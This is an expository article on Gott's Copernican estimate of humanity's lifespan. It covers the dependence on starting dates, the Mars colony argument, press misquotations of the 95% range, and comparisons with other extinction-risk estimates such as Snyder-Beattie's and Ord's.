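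Marshall explains that palaeontologists generally recognise a new species when a new distinguishing feature appears in the fossils, which can be as much as an average species lifespan after its lineage split from another. The average lifespans of mammal species are measured from such fossils, so a fair comparison should put the age of *H. sapiens* at about 300,000 years. The species may be even older, because the oldest known fossil is unlikely to date from the true beginning, especially when a species is known from only a few sites.

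Gott compares humans with other "intelligent species", by which he means species that can reason abstractly and ask how long they will last. This suggests a different starting date for the estimate, the time when people began to do that, which can't be determined from bones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, and date the widespread appearance of modern behaviour in Europe and western Asia to about 45,000 years ago. They also consider counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, which they take to be 2 million years old.

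| Starting point | Present age | 95% interval under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modern behaviour widespread in Europe and western Asia | 45,000 years | 1,150 to 1.8 million years |
| Early art and advanced tools in Africa | 164,000 years | 4,200 to 6.4 million years |
| Gott's figure | 200,000 years | 5,128 to 7.8 million years |
| Jebel Irhoud fossils | 300,000 years | 7,700 to 11.7 million years |
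| Split from Neanderthals and Denisovans, latest genetic date | 550,000 years | 14,000 to 21 million years |
| The same split, earliest genetic date | 765,000 years | 20,000 to 30 million years |
| The same split, 2025 Yunxian study | 1.32 million years | 34,000 to 51 million years |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 51,000 to 78 million years |

Taking the species' age as 300,000 years instead of 200,000 raises both limits by half, which is a small change for an interval whose upper limit is about 1,500 times its lower one. Whether to count from the start of modern behaviour or from the origin of the whole genus matters far more, because it changes both limits by a factor of more than 40.

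An estimate based on the age of the genus should be compared with the lifespans of other genera. One of the fossil estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 0.165 extinctions per million genus-years, or an average lifespan of about 6 million years. If the risk of extinction is constant, a genus would last between about 150,000 and 22 million more years.

### What counts as the end

Wilson points out that after a million years or so, a species may have died out, split into several, or changed enough for biologists to call it a different one. A species can therefore disappear from the fossil record while its lineage continues. To the extent that the mammal averages include species that evolved into others, they overstate the risk that humans will leave no descendants.

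If "the human species" means only *Homo sapiens*, it could end within Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years without a catastrophe, by evolving into a new species.

Gott says that the end comes when the thing you are observing no longer exists or nobody is left to observe it. This doesn't settle whether a successor species would count. In the New Scientist article, he considers whether we could improve our chances of survival by using genetic engineering and computers to create new intelligent species, including machines, but he thinks this may be a false hope. If a discovery made in our century gave our "intelligent lineage" another billion years, nearly all of its members would live after the discovery, and you would probably be one of them. He therefore asks why you aren't already an intelligent machine or genetically engineered.

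In that argument, Gott counts successor species as part of our lineage. But if descendant species count, it is hard to see why ancestral species shouldn't, and Gott calls *H. erectus* our ancestor. To keep the starting age at 200,000 years, he would need to show that the relevant kind of intelligence began with our species. If it began with the genus *Homo*, his upper limit would be 78 million years.

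## How the figure has been used in debates about human survival

Gott has mainly used the estimate to argue that people should settle other planets while they still can. In the 1993 paper, he also applied the delta-t argument to human spaceflight, then 32 years old, and estimated that it would last another 10 months to 1,248 years. A long gap between flights wouldn't count as the end. On this estimate, spaceflight will probably end long before the species does. If nobody has settled elsewhere by then, he warns, humans will be stuck on Earth, facing the same risks that wipe out other mammals.

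### The case for a Mars colony

Gott wants a Mars colony soon because spaceflight is young, not because he foresees a particular danger. By his rule, spaceflight in 2007 had about a 1 in 45 chance of ending each year, more than 4,000 times the rate for the species. It also had even odds of lasting another 45 years, so Gott made that his deadline for the colony. He wants the colony to be self-supporting because governments may stop paying for it, much as Egypt stopped building pyramids and China ended the voyages that had taken its ships to Africa.

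Gott calculates that eight colonists would need about 500 tons on the Martian surface, including their transport and emergency return vehicles. Over the previous 45 years, NASA had launched about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit, enough to deliver about 2,100 tons to Mars. Repeating that effort would therefore deliver about four times what the colony needs.

Gott says that one colony might "as much as double" our long-term survival prospects, but doubling is the best case. If Earth and Mars each had an independent chance p of lasting, the chance that at least one did would be 2p − p², which is nearly 2p when p is small. If p were 50%, the colony would only raise the chance from 50% to 75%, and the gain would be smaller if one disaster could destroy both.

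Gott also estimates the odds that we will settle another planet. You were born on the first planet that humans have lived on, which he compares to boarding tram number 1 in Jeffreys's puzzle. He gets a 50% chance that humans will ever live on two or more planets. But his formula is for continuous quantities, and planets come in whole numbers. Summing the probabilities over whole numbers of planets, with the same prior, gives 39%.

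In 1993, the median estimate for how much longer human spaceflight would last was 32 years. Human spaceflight is now 65 years old, so it has just outlasted that estimate. Nobody has been to Mars, and Gott's deadline falls in about 2052.

### Whether new technology makes this century special

Science Musings' *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993), a newspaper column published within two weeks of the Nature paper, objects that technology has changed our prospects because it could wipe us out early or "reset" the Copernican clock. The columnist guessed that people would create artificial intelligence more advanced than their own in far less than 5,100 years, and maybe less than 100.

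Gott answered this kind of objection when the science writer Timothy Ferris interviewed him for The New Yorker. He argued that most people live in centuries with high populations, and people make discoveries, so you should expect to live at a time of many interesting discoveries. Farnam Street's *copernican principle* reproduces his reply.

This reply explains why the present needn't surprise us, but it doesn't show that the discoveries leave our prospects unchanged. If more people make more discoveries, they presumably also make more that are dangerous. The reply also assumes that you are a random person, and Gott's rule then puts the chance of extinction within a century far above 1 in 2,000.

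Gott answered the more hopeful view, that our inventions could give our lineage a billion-year future, by asking why you aren't already an intelligent machine.

One version of the birth-rank doomsday argument counts machines as well as humans. Suppose you think two futures are equally likely. In one, 120 billion humans live and then the lineage ends. In the other, machines follow them and bring the total to 120 trillion minds. If you could have been any of these minds, finding yourself among the first 60 billion makes the odds 1,000 to 1 against the future with machines.

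The argument works only if machines count as observers, so that you could have been one. Otherwise, you can't infer anything from being human about how many machines there will be. Gott would probably count them, since his definition of an intelligent species depends only on how it reasons. In their work on extinction rates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also allow observers to be machines and don't require them to be conscious.

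The argument also depends on a factor that both Caves and *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* cancel out for walls. If a future with a thousand times as many minds makes your own existence more probable, the odds return to even.

Accepting the argument doesn't justify ignoring evidence about the machines themselves. If machines do carry on the lineage, everyone born before them can ask Gott's question and get the wrong answer. Those people make up only 0.1% of the minds in the example, but good evidence that such machines are coming could outweigh odds of 1,000 to 1.

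Gott's question also gives no reassurance to people who fear that technology will kill us. His reasoning implies that extinction without successors is more likely, because it would mean fewer minds in total.

The same reasoning applies to Gott's own plan for a Mars colony. If the colony led to humans filling the Galaxy, your being born before that would need explaining. Gott accepts this, and wrote in 1993 that the odds are against our colonising the Galaxy because "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential". He thinks the same is true of aliens. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quotes him telling The New York Times that a significant fraction of them must still be on their home planets. A colony that doubled the number of future humans would fit his argument far better than one that multiplied it by a billion.

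### Press coverage and misquotations

The Associated Press headline about Gott's paper in 1993 began "Repent", although Gott had estimated a 97.5% chance that humans would last at least another 5,100 years. The New York Times headline was "Limits Seen on Human Existence".

The most common mistake is to give the range for our total duration as the time we have left. The American Physical Society's news digest did this within days, in an item reposted as *The Copernican Principle* (1993), which has Gott 95% sure that we have "0.2 to 8 million years left". The digest then joked that his theory, eight days old, would be dead by 20 April 1994. That was 320 days away, or 40 times the theory's age, when the upper limit should have been 39 times, so the writer seems to have made the same mistake twice. (Gott wouldn't have used the formula here anyway, for the same reason that he doesn't use it at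 weddings.)

Glanz (2000) repeated the error in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, a New York Times article which said that humanity is likely to last "200,000 to 8 million years longer". The mistake is easy to make because the abstract of Gott's paper gives only the total lifespan. Under Gott's rule, humans have a 50% chance of lasting at least another 200,000 years, not 97.5%, and the misquoted range has a probability of 48%, not 95%. Glanz also traced the number 39 to a bell curve, which Gott's method doesn't use.

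John Tierney's 2007 New York Times column, *A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization*, opens by mistakenly saying that Gott had "computed with scientific certainty" that humanity would survive at least 5,100 more years. Even if you accept Gott's assumptions, his method leaves a 1 in 40 chance that humanity won't survive that long. Tierney gives the full range correctly later in the column.

*How to Predict Everything* (Ferris 1999), a New Yorker article, reports Gott's figures correctly. Ferris asked his friends how long humans would last, and most said either less than 200 years or more than 10 million. Gott thought they answered this way because people like to think they live in special times, near the beginning or the end. Gott's rule gives the two answers a combined probability of about 2%.

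The columnist at Science Musings quoted Gott's 95% range correctly but called it essentially meaningless, since he could also claim 99% confidence in a range of 1,005 years to 39.8 million. His arithmetic is right, but both ranges come from the same probabilities, and any forecast gets wider when you ask for more confidence.

### Writers on existential risk

People who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, know Gott's figure well but don't rely on it much. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They correctly report Gott's lower limit as at most a 2.5% chance that humanity won't last another 5,100 years. They list it alongside a 20% chance of not surviving the next century, which the astrophysicist Fergus Simpson calculated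 from another version of the doomsday argument.

They rate such arguments "High" for accessibility, because anyone can do the calculation, and "Very Low" for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They complain that authors seldom repeat the calculation with different assumptions, which would show how much the answer depends on them.

Beard and colleagues still see a use for these arguments in choosing a prior. The prior has a large effect on estimates of human extinction because there is very little evidence, whereas most sciences gather enough evidence to correct a poor one. They say Leslie uses doomsday reasoning in this way. He starts from the known dangers and adjusts for our place in the birth order, so he does not need Gott's range. Bostrom, who counts births, rejects Gott's range in years.

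Brewer and colleagues apply Gott's reasoning to the number of people instead of the number of years. They put the number of people born so far at about 50 billion and note that this figure depends on which prehistoric populations count as human.

### The same 200,000 years as a limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Gott for the idea of learning from how long humans have survived, but they draw a more limited conclusion. They ask how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be without making our survival so far very surprising. If the risk is constant, as in Gott's mammal estimate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is 10% at a yearly risk of about 1 in 87,000, and one in a million at about 1 in 14,000. They conclude with modest confidence that the true risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and they are almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000.

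These are only upper limits. A natural extinction risk near zero would fit the record even better, so they don't show when humans will probably die out. Gott's present rate of 1 in 200,000 per year is below both limits.

A forecast would require a prior for the yearly risk of extinction. Treating every value as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, gives Gott's rule again. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate only an upper limit on the risk, so they don't have to defend a prior.

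They also consider whether the record is misleading, since nobody would be here to study it if humans had died out early. If a species needs a long time to become able to study its own past, every species that does so will find a long record, even if it survived by luck. They test several models of this. In the simplest, where the ability arises by a single chance event, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to no more than about 1 in 53,000. The record would be worthless as evidence only if the ability took a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

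The rates of known natural disasters also fit the limits. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions happen about once every 30 million. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one killed everyone. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

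### Estimates that include human-made risks

Gott's estimate of a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction per century is far lower than some estimates that take account of modern dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000. These are his own judgements after looking at each danger in turn, and they include disasters that would leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

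| Estimate | What it measures | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | Extinction from any cause, knowing only the species' age | 1 in 2,000 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 200,000-year record | Upper limit on natural extinction, modest confidence | 1 in 870 |
| The same, near certainty | Upper limit on natural extinction | 1 in 140 |
| The same, 2-million-year record of *Homo* | Upper limit on natural extinction, modest confidence | 1 in 8,700 |
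| Ord, natural risks | Extinction or permanent ruin from natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ord, all risks | Extinction or permanent ruin from any cause | 1 in 6 |

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate covers more than extinction, so you can't compare it directly with Gott's figure. The two approaches still conflict, because anyone who puts the chance of extinction this century above 2.5% has to reject Gott's lower limit.

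Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough example of how easily a human-made risk could exceed Gott's figure. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. The higher figure is as large as the risk Gott's rule gives for a whole century.

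### Why a long record reveals little about new dangers

Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 of the past 200,000 years. The earlier years don't help estimate the risk from nuclear war, because nobody could have started one. Applied to those 81 years, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method rules out, with modest confidence, only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. If the true risk were 1% a year, humans would have had a 44% chance of surviving those 81 years and would have a 63% chance of dying out in the next century.

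The long record is more useful for old dangers that modern life has made worse. If someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the record allows, and possibly 870 times, for the claim to be true. Air travel might have increased the danger, but the claim needs evidence of a very large increase.

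Gott's defenders can reply that he did not base his estimate on a list of dangers, and that nobody knows whether intelligent species usually survive their own inventions. Gott notes that statisticians sometimes call a vague prior like his a "public policy prior", because people who otherwise disagree can all use it.

Gott's reasoning works as long as nobody has relevant evidence about how long humans will survive. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, which is sympathetic to Gott, accepts his kind of argument only on that condition. The existence of nuclear weapons is such evidence, although it is hard to say how much it should change his estimated range.

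A defender of Gott's rule could also argue that every intelligent species probably invents dangerous technology at some point. If observers at random moments in the histories of all these species used the rule, about 95% would still be right. But most of those moments could fall long before the dangerous inventions or long after them. The rule could therefore succeed overall but fail badly for people who live within a century of inventing nuclear weapons, just as it can work for a whole list of dogs but fail for the six oldest.
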